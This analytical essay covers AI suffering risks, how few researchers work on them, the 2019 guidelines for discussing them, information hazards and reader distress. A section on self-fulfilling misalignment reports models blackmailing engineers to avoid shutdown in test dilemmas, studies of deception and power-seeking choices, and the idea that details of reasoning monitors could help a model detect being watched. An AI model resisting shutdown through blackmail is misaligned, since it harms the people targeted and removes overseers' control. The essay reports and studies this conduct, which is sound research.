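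Because some disasters are easy to avert, someone else may avert them without the center's help. Suppose AI systems would adopt safe improvements in 95% of dangerous conflicts anyway, and the center's work raises this to 96%. That would remove a fifth of the remaining danger from conflict. If conflict accounts for half of all expected suffering, total suffering would fall by 10%, a large reduction for a handful of researchers to achieve. For someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and expects 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, this would be worth about as much as raising humanity's chance of survival by 0.09 percentage points. For someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness, it would be worth a full percentage point.

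Althaus and Gloor's claim is therefore plausible for malicious AI and for conflicts between AI systems, where researchers know what they want to prevent and have methods to try. It is much less plausible for suffering that arises as a side effect of economic growth or space settlement. Nobody has found a comparably specific way to prevent that suffering, and greater concern for the victims might increase their number.

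## Why few AI safety researchers work on s-risks

Fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 work on AI alignment and control, which is at least 20 times as many. But it adds that many other risks each have only tens of people working on them. Because such small numbers are common among neglected problems, the number working on s-risks may need less of a special explanation than it first seems.

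S-risk research has few staff and little money, even at the Center on Long-Term Risk, one of two organizations that 80,000 Hours lists as central to the field. Clifton stepped down as the center's director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, who took over the research, left in August. With fewer staff, the center set aside most of its community building, the work that brings in new people. In December it appealed for $400,000. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming, which is also a neglected cause.

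The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* attributes slow progress on safe Pareto improvements to "very limited capacity". By mid-2026 the center had hired one researcher for its experiments on AI personas, but Daniel Tan, who had led the work on inoculation prompting, had gone on sabbatical to join an alignment team elsewhere and might not return.

Some people do want to work on s-risks. The center's 2025 summer fellowship drew a record number of applications, but it took only four fellows so that each would have a good mentor. In 2026 it took eight, of whom six worked on personas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on broader s-risk strategy. We don't know how many of the rejected applicants were good enough, but the number of researchers is probably limited by a shortage of jobs and mentors as well as a lack of interest.

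### The subject without the name

The field's shared plans give s-risks little attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws together proposals from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries. Its chapters on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, child abuse images, users' mental health and loss of control, but don't mention suffering risks or the welfare of AI systems.

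They do include some of the same research. One section calls for AI agents that can cooperate safely and avoid conflict with one another. Another discusses whether a model's persona stays the same in new situations. It cites the Center on Long-Term Risk's case for studying personas, but only where it expresses doubt that such research can yield strong guarantees. The contributors wanted to list technical priorities that companies and governments could agree on, so the omission of s-risks shows that they are not a shared priority, but not that the contributors considered and rejected them.

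The headcount has a similar limitation, because it includes only people who work explicitly on s-risks. The center helped discover emergent misalignment, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere then began studying it. An OpenAI researcher who has never heard the term "s-risk" but finds out why models start to behave maliciously may do as much to prevent one as someone at the center.

### What people say about their reasons

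No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers why they don't work on s-risks. Asking them for the chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment" doesn't help, because two researchers could both answer 25% while one expects disempowered humans to live comfortably and the other expects them to live in torment. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues concerned the general public, and the Facebook poll about drowning in lava reached effective altruists, most of whom may not have worked on AI.

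The most direct evidence is a LessWrong discussion that began when GPT-4 was still new. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Dawn Drescher asked why so few people in effective altruism and AI safety prioritize s-risks. Drescher, whose exchange rate of roughly 300 million to one was mentioned earlier, is hardly neutral and considers s-risks more important, more neglected and easier to reduce than misalignment.

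Drescher proposed several explanations and invited readers to vote on them and add their own. The subject may be too sad, or s-risks may seem too unlikely. People may think that only negative utilitarians need to care, or fear that talking about s-risks will encourage someone to destroy the world. They may care less about s-risks because the victims will probably be digital minds rather than themselves. Or they may have tried the work and found no role that suited them.

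These replies are weak evidence. The people who wrote them chose to do so, many were guessing at other people's motives, and forum readers aren't a sample of AI safety researchers. Even a lopsided vote would show which answer readers liked, not how many researchers had turned down the work for that reason. One reader also objected that the question was advocacy, since calling people "complacent" implies they ought to be more worried. The replies still show which reasons some people hold, and some of those reasons can be checked against other facts.

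### Different values

Some respondents don't find suffering as bad as Drescher does. Drescher asked one of them, Charlie Steiner, whether he would refuse to shorten his life by three hours to avoid one hour of the worst pain he had ever felt. Steiner said he basically would, though he might answer differently on some days. For him, then, an hour of that pain is less than three times as bad as an ordinary hour of life is good. This ratio is so far from 300 million partly because the two people have different pains in mind, but no likely forecast about AI would lead them to the same priorities.

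Drescher replies that concern about involuntary suffering is probably as common as fear of death. That may well be true, but a person can care about both and still put extinction first. One respondent on the effective altruism forum's copy of *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* called s-risks their second-highest priority. If a thousand researchers all ranked s-risks second and each took a job on their first priority, nobody would work on s-risks, just as if none of them cared.

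Different values alone could explain the numbers. If one AI safety researcher in 20 gave suffering enough weight to put s-risks first, and all of them acted on it, about 50 people would work on s-risks. Nobody knows the true share. The main employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk, selects for such values, or at least advertises them. Its *About us* page states that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". Most longtermists seem to disagree, and a researcher who does may conclude that the work is not meant for them.

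### Low estimates and doubts about what anyone can do

80,000 Hours ranks s-risks below its top problems partly because it thinks outcomes worse than extinction are unlikely, and partly because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on s-risks. Because it advises people on careers, its view probably affects how many people work on s-risks, as well as helping to explain why so few do.

Several respondents to Drescher also thought s-risks unlikely. One guessed that this was the most common reason for not working on them, since nobody powerful is aiming for a terrible future. Another saw no realistic way for an AI to want suffering but expected human sadists to torture digital copies of people for fun. People who call s-risks too unlikely may therefore often be judging only the scenario they happened to hear about.

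Drescher guesses that the chance of an s-risk by shortly after superintelligence arrives is between 0.1% and 10%. Drescher argues that even if s-risks are ten times less likely than extinction, this can't settle which to prioritize, because s-risks come out ahead by a factor of 10¹² on scale, neglectedness and tractability combined. Almost all of that factor must come from how bad the suffering would be. Someone with an exchange rate near 1 would get a far smaller factor, so a tenfold difference in probability could easily be decisive for them. It is therefore hard to tell whether few researchers work on s-risks because they think s-risks are unlikely or because they have different values, since a low probability estimate matters much more to people who also have those values.

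Other respondents doubted that the work would help. Garrett Baker, a LessWrong user, expects a superintelligence to find the best bargaining methods without human help. He also doesn't care whether misaligned AIs fight, because they would threaten each other with things that mean nothing to us, such as fewer paperclips. He does take seriously the s-risk of a near miss, where an AI keeps people alive without caring whether they are in pain. Someone with this view would see a point in researching alignment failures but not conflict.

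A related belief is that alignment work already covers s-risks. One respondent was "quite concerned" about s-risks but thought that the two subjects call for similar insights. The belief is partly right, for reasons given earlier, but people who think one job reduces both extinction risk and s-risks have no reason to take a more obscure job that reduces only s-risks, the less likely danger. A commenter on MichaelStJules's question about AI safety work went further and argued that we are so clueless about the far future that even people focused on suffering should aim first for a long period of careful reflection.

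### Unfamiliarity and the lack of a way in

Some people have not come across the arguments for working on s-risks, or have seen them in a form they can't use. A 16-year-old who replied to Drescher had tried reading essays by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik, Vinding and Baumann, but found them too hard and theoretical. He wanted to know how likely AI systems are to have feelings, and whether there could be an s-risk if they have none. He couldn't find the answers, and it is reasonable to want them before choosing a career.

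Unfamiliarity with s-risks explains the choices of newcomers better than those of the people who have shaped the field. Bostrom was already writing about fates worse than extinction in 2002, and Christiano, MacAskill and Ord have all written about how good or bad the long-term future may be. They know the arguments but mostly work on other things.

Another respondent pointed out that even people who are convinced that s-risks matter often can't find a way to work on them. A nurse who reads a book about AI would need a new degree and several years of savings, and would then compete for a handful of places. This problem affects all of AI safety, but it is worse in s-risk research, which has two main organizations. Drescher had the same trouble despite a background in computer science, found that feedback on research came too slowly to stay engaged, and ended up working on funding instead.

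### Aversion and the psychological account

Althaus and Gloor suggested in their 2016 essay that part of the explanation is psychological. Astronomical suffering is very unpleasant to think about, so people may avoid the subject or persuade themselves too easily that it will never happen.

One reader of Drescher's question wrote that past trauma related to pain made it frightening and unproductive to think about s-risks for long, and that "the fear is what keeps me away". The reader guessed that a few alignment researchers avoid the subject for similar reasons. Drescher replied that the daily work consists of writing papers and game theory simulations, and that it is easy to forget about the suffering while doing it.

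However, aversion to thinking about suffering seems inadequate as a general explanation. AI safety researchers already spend their working lives on the possible death of everyone they know. The effective altruism movement, from which much of the field came, has also put a great deal of effort into factory farming, where the suffering is real, extreme and documented on video. People who can face that should be able to face a hypothetical version. Those who can bear to think about suffering may mostly go to work on animals, but then the shortage in AI safety would come from competition for such people as well as from aversion.

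The psychological account also risks explaining away honest disagreement. Steiner and Baker each gave a reason for their view, and attributing their conclusions to wishful thinking lets us avoid answering them. They could dismiss our conclusions in the same way, by saying that gloomy or anxious people find s-risks more plausible than they are. Both explanations might be true of some people, but neither is evidence about how likely s-risks are. The account would be worth more if someone tested it, for instance by describing the same future vividly to one group and dryly to another, then checking whether the first group rated it less likely.

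### Reputation

Warning about s-risks can make researchers sound like preachers. When a LessWrong post, *AI doomers should raise hell*, proposed putting more stress on fates worse than death, a commenter replied that people would dismiss this as religious apocalypse thinking "dressed in scientific language", and that s-risks are harder to defend because they are more speculative than extinction. Researchers who have only recently persuaded politicians to take extinction seriously may not want to risk that credibility on something stranger. Some also think s-risks should be discussed only in private, because the subject is associated with people who might welcome the end of the world.

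Drescher mentions a related suspicion that the rich technology founders who pay for much of this research prefer exciting projects to grim ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's donors are evidence against a strong version of this suspicion, since they include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support mainstream work on AI risk.

If reputation were the main obstacle, changing the vocabulary should help, and there are signs that it does. The center now says it works on "harmful propensities in AI systems and cooperation failures", and its research on personas has reached many people who would never have joined an s-risk organization. But these people were interested in a result about language models, and they might not prioritize s-risks even if the name were less alarming.

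Of these explanations, different values and low estimates have the most support, because people give them as their own reasons and 80,000 Hours acts on a low estimate. The shortage of positions limits even those who are persuaded. Aversion and reputation surely keep some people away, but the only evidence for them is a few comments, several of which describe other people's motives.

### Whether alignment researchers are better placed

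Gloor, who was among the first to work on s-risks, thinks that the people who started the field may not be the best ones to continue it. They began with moral views on which astronomical suffering would matter more than anything else, then looked for ways it could happen, rather than starting with a problem they knew how to solve. This didn't give them special skill in machine learning. Yet many of the most promising precautions depend on how developers design and train advanced AI, for example on whether training produces spiteful motives, and alignment researchers understand this better than almost anyone.

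Gloor asks alignment researchers, mainly those who like to think about the big picture, to give s-risks some of their attention without changing careers. They could watch for chances to take precautions that require little effort, since it may be too early to design these until we know what the most powerful systems will look like. Those who have lost hope in alignment could still try to influence which kind of misaligned AI we get. If 1,000 researchers each gave 5% of their time, they would add the equivalent of 50 full-time people and at least double the field.

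AI safety researchers don't need to adopt suffering-focused ethics to work on s-risks. Gloor appeals to a rule that many people already accept: you should help with what others care about when you can help greatly with little sacrifice. That rule justifies spending an afternoon checking whether a single error could reverse an AI's goals, but not obviously a year on safe Pareto improvements. If Christiano is right about how soon a takeover could come, even 5% of an alignment researcher's time is a lot to give up. For this sort of reason, Drescher would rather recruit people from outside both fields.

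The skills gap has also narrowed since Gloor described it. The center now runs its own experiments on language models, and the alignment team Tan joined evidently thought his skills would transfer. But his move also shows the difficulty of relying on people who can do either kind of work. An alignment researcher who is good at reducing s-risks is usually good at reducing extinction risk too, and most of the jobs, colleagues and money are in work on extinction risk.

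## Information hazards, distress and agreed rules for discussion

In 2019, people who worked mainly on s-risks and people who worked mainly on extinction produced two sets of guidelines for how each group should write about the other's concerns. They first shared the guidelines only in private. Vollmer and colleagues at the Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran the research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote the set for suffering-focused writers. Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote the set for longtermists who hope for a large and happy future.

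### The rules for suffering-focused writers

Vollmer and colleagues feared that someone might read about s-risks and conclude that it would be good to cause human extinction. Philosophers use that conclusion as an objection to certain moral views, but a few readers might take it as advice. A person who holds all three of the following beliefs is, they thought, especially likely to do harm:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
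- We should always do what we ourselves expect to have the best results, even if it breaks ordinary moral rules and most people object.
- We should take our ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

The foundation already argued against ignoring ordinary moral rules, and it didn't want to discourage people from acting on ideas, which is central to effective altruism. The remaining concern was that its own writing might spread a negative view of the future.

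Suppose that 100,000 people read about s-risks, 10% of them come to expect a bad future, 1% of those disregard ordinary moral rules, and 1% of those act on extreme conclusions, leaving one dangerous reader. Halving any of the three shares halves the danger, so this alone is no reason to prefer saying less about how bad the future might be. Saying less would also make it harder to set priorities, which requires discussing whether the future will be good, while repeating that violence is wrong does little harm. However, writers control what they publish better than they control what their readers think about moral rules.

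Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without saying how the future could be bad overall. Anyone who did discuss that should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments and, if appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept them. All writers should promote compromise, including moral trade. They should describe suffering vividly only where the main point requires it, because graphic descriptions can lead to rash decisions and make an outcome seem likelier than it is. Before publishing, they should imagine what their least sophisticated reader might conclude. The advice covered everything from social media to scholarly publications, and riskier material could circulate privately among researchers.

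The guidelines also rejected violence outright, although Vollmer and colleagues knew of no cases. Like Tomasik, they expected violence to backfire, partly by destroying the trust that gave suffering reducers access to AI researchers and donors.

### The rules for everyone else

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asked other longtermists to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives. Beckstead also asked them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that survival guarantees a wonderful future. The guidelines recommend pointing out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very good for many happy generations to exist, or that future lives will be good on average.

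The request the Effective Altruism Foundation cared about most, which appeared in bold for that reason, was to mention ways of preventing astronomical harm, such as approaches to AI alignment designed for that purpose. Beckstead recommended this only to writers who were comfortable with it, whose audience was open to unusual ideas, and who followed the foundation's guidelines.

Five organizations endorsed Beckstead's document: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman also endorsed it. These were among the most influential organizations and writers in longtermism.

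Both documents prioritized honesty over cooperation when the two conflicted. Beckstead wrote that it would be counterproductive for anyone to treat an idea as more plausible than they thought it was, or to support proposals they found unpromising.

### Knutsson's criticism

Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (as the Center on Long-Term Risk was then called), was a doctoral student in Stockholm when he received both documents in July 2019. By the end of the month he had asked the institute to remove him from its website, and in October he published a long criticism. He argued that people were using money and connections behind the scenes to influence which moral views others defended in public.

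Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million in the same month that Knutsson saw the guidelines, and Beckstead was one of the two people who had investigated the grant. Knutsson gathered from a manager at the foundation that it might not have received the grant without writing the guidelines. He also recalls hearing that he could probably get funding himself if he followed them. The guidelines suggested that writers cite Beckstead's dissertation and works by several people who had endorsed his document. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's two directors, asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges didn't pursue it.

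Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the only motive. Several endorsers have written favorably about utilitarianism, which can also justify killing if the results are good enough, and nobody asked them to write less about it. Beckstead did ask them to counter extremism by mentioning moral uncertainty and moral trade.

That autumn, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. By his account, it replied only that it had nothing to add to its page about the grant. Knutsson also asked Torges similar questions. Torges first said that he couldn't share more, and then that the foundation didn't want to discuss it with Knutsson.

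### The replies

On the effective altruism forum, most commenters on Knutsson's essay were unsympathetic. In the discussion, titled *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, one critic said that guidelines against encouraging people to end the world "seem very reasonable". The same critic objected that Knutsson had not given the people he accused a chance to respond, and a second critic objected that he had published confidential correspondence. Another commenter defended Knutsson's complaint that effective altruists presented competing moral views unfairly, contrary to academic practice.

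In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation acknowledged that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner, and it then made them public. It said it felt responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritize s-risks because of its work also shared its commitment against violence. It also expected the guidelines to make large funders more interested in s-risks, citing Open Philanthropy's grant as an example.

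A commenter on those plans thought the exchange was lopsided. The commenter argued that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally should worry about astronomical suffering anyway, so they gave up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values. The foundation replied that both documents recommended mentioning moral uncertainty, and that balanced arguments are more persuasive. When the commenter asked whether people could still argue publicly against prioritizing work on extinction, the foundation answered briefly that this seemed fine.

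The commenter had a point, though Beckstead's request to flag assumptions about the value of future generations concerns values as well as facts. Still, mentioning such an assumption once is a smaller concession than avoiding one's main conclusion.

Knutsson's strongest complaint is about secrecy. A funder may reasonably refuse to support writing it considers dangerous, but if one of its employees helps arrange what grant recipients emphasize, readers should know, because they might otherwise take the recipients' silence for a lack of conviction. The evidence that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant is much weaker. It consists mainly of Knutsson's memory of a conversation, and the foundation's hope that the guidelines would attract funders doesn't show that any funder required them.

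### Effects on visibility

When Torges sent Knutsson the documents, he wrote that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He expected a gain elsewhere, because the foundation had been able to comment on important 80,000 Hours articles and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and far more people would read these than the foundation's own essays.

So the guidelines may have drawn attention to s-risks as a practical problem and away from s-risks as a reason to doubt that survival is good. In May 2019 the foundation held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy, including some from OpenAI and DeepMind. Before 2018 it had struggled to get such people's attention. But we can't tell how much the guidelines contributed to this change, because the foundation had already decided, after feedback from other effective altruists,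 to do less public moral advocacy and more research.

The guidelines also didn't stop people from publishing the arguments. Knutsson's paper appeared with its title unchanged. In 2020 Magnus Vinding published a book defending suffering-focused ethics, and he rejected the suggestion that such a book was uncooperative.

Still, the published literature is probably a biased sample of what suffering-focused people think. Some who expect the future to be bad overall have had a reason not to write about it, and in 2019 the foundation shared nine articles and working papers only with its workshop participants. Someone who counts published essays may therefore underestimate how many people hold the most pessimistic views.

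### What an information hazard is

The wish to keep some ideas about s-risks private has a more general basis in the concept of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or a general idea whose details a capable person could work out, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to well-known information can also be hazardous, because a person who wants to do harm has countless options and may not know which would work best. Bostrom also describes evocation hazards, in which a vivid account has psychological effects that a dry account of the same facts would not.

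People sometimes use "information hazard" only for ideas that hurt whoever learns them. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that this is a mistake, since the most serious hazards usually threaten other people. It also suggests the term "potential information hazard" when we have no specific reason to expect harm. That term better describes most writing about s-risks.

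The restriction to true information also matters. Spreading a frightening but impossible scenario can still cause harm, but the best response may be to explain the error, which is difficult if nobody is allowed to discuss the scenario.

Discussing s-risks raises worries that it could inspire harmful people, influence AI systems or distress readers. A precaution against one of these may do nothing about the others. Calm language, for instance, may make readers less distressed, but it doesn't hide an idea from someone who wants to use it to cause harm.

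### Ideas that could inspire harmful people

Some readers might conclude that extinction would be good, while others who want power might learn that people would give up a great deal to prevent suffering. The general idea gives those seeking power little help, because criminals and tyrants have always threatened what their victims love. A detailed account of which threats would work against which people or AI systems would help them more.

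It therefore makes sense to discuss the general problem openly while taking care with the details. Research on surrogate goals shows that this is possible, because people can understand the method and look for flaws in it using an example no more disturbing than hostile advertisements.

### Giving an AI ideas

Some people worry that discussing threats to create suffering might "give an ASI ideas", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for three reasons that the benefits of open discussion far outweigh this risk.

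- A threat to harm simulated beings wouldn't move most people. A president would ignore it, and anyone willing to make it could more easily threaten the president's career or family.
- A superintelligence would think of such threats itself. It would have read the whole internet, and the idea of threatening people with torment is thousands of years old.
- A small closed group is unlikely to solve a complex problem, so more people should work on it.

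The point about presidents is true but doesn't address s-risk researchers' main concern, which is conflict between AI systems. An AI that cared about all sentient beings might take a threat to simulated ones very seriously. The argument that a superintelligence needs no help from us is much stronger, because if it can outwit every human negotiator, it can work out that threats are effective.

One commenter thought the arguments had some merit but objected to how the writer had published them. The commenter argued that the writer should first have discussed them privately with the people who were most worried, because it is easier to publish a dangerous idea later than to withdraw it. The commenter was concerned about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one member of a group can act for all of them. Suppose ten people each consider publishing something harmful, and each has an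 independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The writer replied that many private conversations had produced no convincing counterargument. The commenter had already suggested that readers might not find one in the public debate either, because people who think a subject is dangerous avoid explaining why in public. This is a fair warning about one-sided debates, but such silence also prevents outsiders from checking the case for secrecy, and a group that never has to defend its reasons publicly may keep bad ones for a long time.

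### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

Even if a superintelligence would know about threats anyway, the text that its predecessors learn from might affect how inclined they are to make them. During pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict a huge amount of text, including many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive or attack people. A model that learns from these how AI systems behave might behave that way itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

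*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now believes that this behavior came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, as Euronews (2026) reported. Some of Anthropic's earlier models used blackmail in up to 96% of tests, but models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never done so, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Anthropic found that training models on stories about AI systems behaving admirably helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, its statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have.

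The improvement doesn't prove that Anthropic is right about the cause, because good examples might have corrected the behavior wherever it came from. To test the cause, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on data that differs only in its text about AI.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary text. For another, they replaced most text about AI, along with fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000, with other text. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first column of results, but not those in the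 second.

| What the model had read about AI | Bad choices, situations like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI led these models to make worse choices. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and none in the other situations. Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI. This may be because many of the good examples showed an AI considering and rejecting a harmful action, whereas a model trained on almost no text about AI has no such examples to learn from.

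Developers train models further before releasing them, and this extra training reduced the differences but did not remove them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it is easier to train away behavior that a model has already learned to recognize. But when the team added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

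These models are small and far behind current ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. Most of the scenarios also involved things like deception, flattery and seeking power rather than cruelty. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow training on narrowly bad data. This is the effect that most worries people who work on s-risks.

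The results still give s-risk writers little reason to stop. Suppose they publish 1,000 essays of 5,000 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. That is 5 million tokens, a thousandth of the 5 billion tokens of bad examples that Tice and colleagues added to the main stage of pretraining to get a rise of six percentage points. A few essays might matter more if a model's training data contained almost nothing else on the subject, and nobody yet knows whether the effect depends on the share of such text or its absolute amount. But developers can leave essays out of the training data or add many good examples, and writers can't remove existing films and novels. If such text is dangerous, developers can take precautions only because somebody has discussed the danger.

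The case for withholding some technical details is stronger. Tice and colleagues mention descriptions of how researchers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching it. The same might apply to the exact scenarios researchers use to test whether a model will make cruel threats.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea about AI and suffering followed a July 2010 post in which a LessWrong user called Roko speculated that a future AI might punish certain people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made the idea famous. Yudkowsky later said he had not thought the argument was correct, but had been shocked that someone who believed an idea was dangerous would post it publicly.

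Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that experts feared the idea. The idea got a memorable name, Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and journalists wrote about it for years. Hardly anyone who has examined the argument accepts it, but the ban also made it harder for anxious readers to find the objections on the site where the idea had started.

In 2011 Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire because they make the secret look valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Such examples are all failures, since we never hear about the ideas that stayed secret. They are a good argument against conspicuous bans, but not against asking a friend to read a draft before posting it. If a mistaken idea is already public, a calm refutation will usually do more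 good than deletion.

### Distress

There seems to be no published study of how often people become anxious about worst-case AI futures, how severe the anxiety is or how long it lasts. The evidence consists of personal accounts. One reader told Drescher that past trauma made the subject frightening, and a few people reportedly had nightmares about Roko's basilisk. These accounts show that some people do feel distress, but not how common it is or how much of it comes from the ideas rather than from anxiety they already had.

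Vollmer and colleagues introduced the rule about vivid descriptions mainly to prevent rash actions, but it also bears on how people judge probability. A detailed picture of torment is easy to remember, and people tend to judge events that come to mind easily as more likely. Added detail is not evidence, however, and if anything it makes a scenario less probable, because more things have to be true at once.

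Writers can also consider what they want readers to do. An article that describes research on a danger, as well as the danger itself, gives readers something to do besides worry. Writers shouldn't hide bad news, though, because readers who suspect that a writer is being soothing instead of accurate have no reason to feel reassured.

Vinding (2021) argues in *Suffering-focused ethics and the importance of happiness* that people who do want to work on the problem need a reasonably satisfied mind to keep working productively. Someone who gives priority to suffering may feel guilty about enjoying life, but Vinding thinks their own well-being helps them prevent suffering and makes others more willing to join them. Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose* gives practical advice on self-compassion, motivation, habits and relationships. The advice is sensible, and exhausted people probably do achieve less,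 but nobody seems to have tested whether it relieves distress about s-risks in particular.

There is much better evidence on anxiety in general. Many trials have found that cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to examine frightening thoughts and gradually stop avoiding what they fear, helps with anxiety disorders. It probably helps at least somewhat when the fear is about AI. Someone whose worry about the subject regularly disturbs their sleep or work can reasonably see a doctor or therapist without first deciding how likely s-risks are.

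Some facts about s-risks may also ease readers' distress. In most scenarios researchers discuss, the victims are animals or digital minds that don't yet exist, not the people reading about them. 80,000 Hours considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely. A few dozen people already work on s-risks and others can join them, so someone who finds the subject unbearable can leave it alone and do good in other ways.
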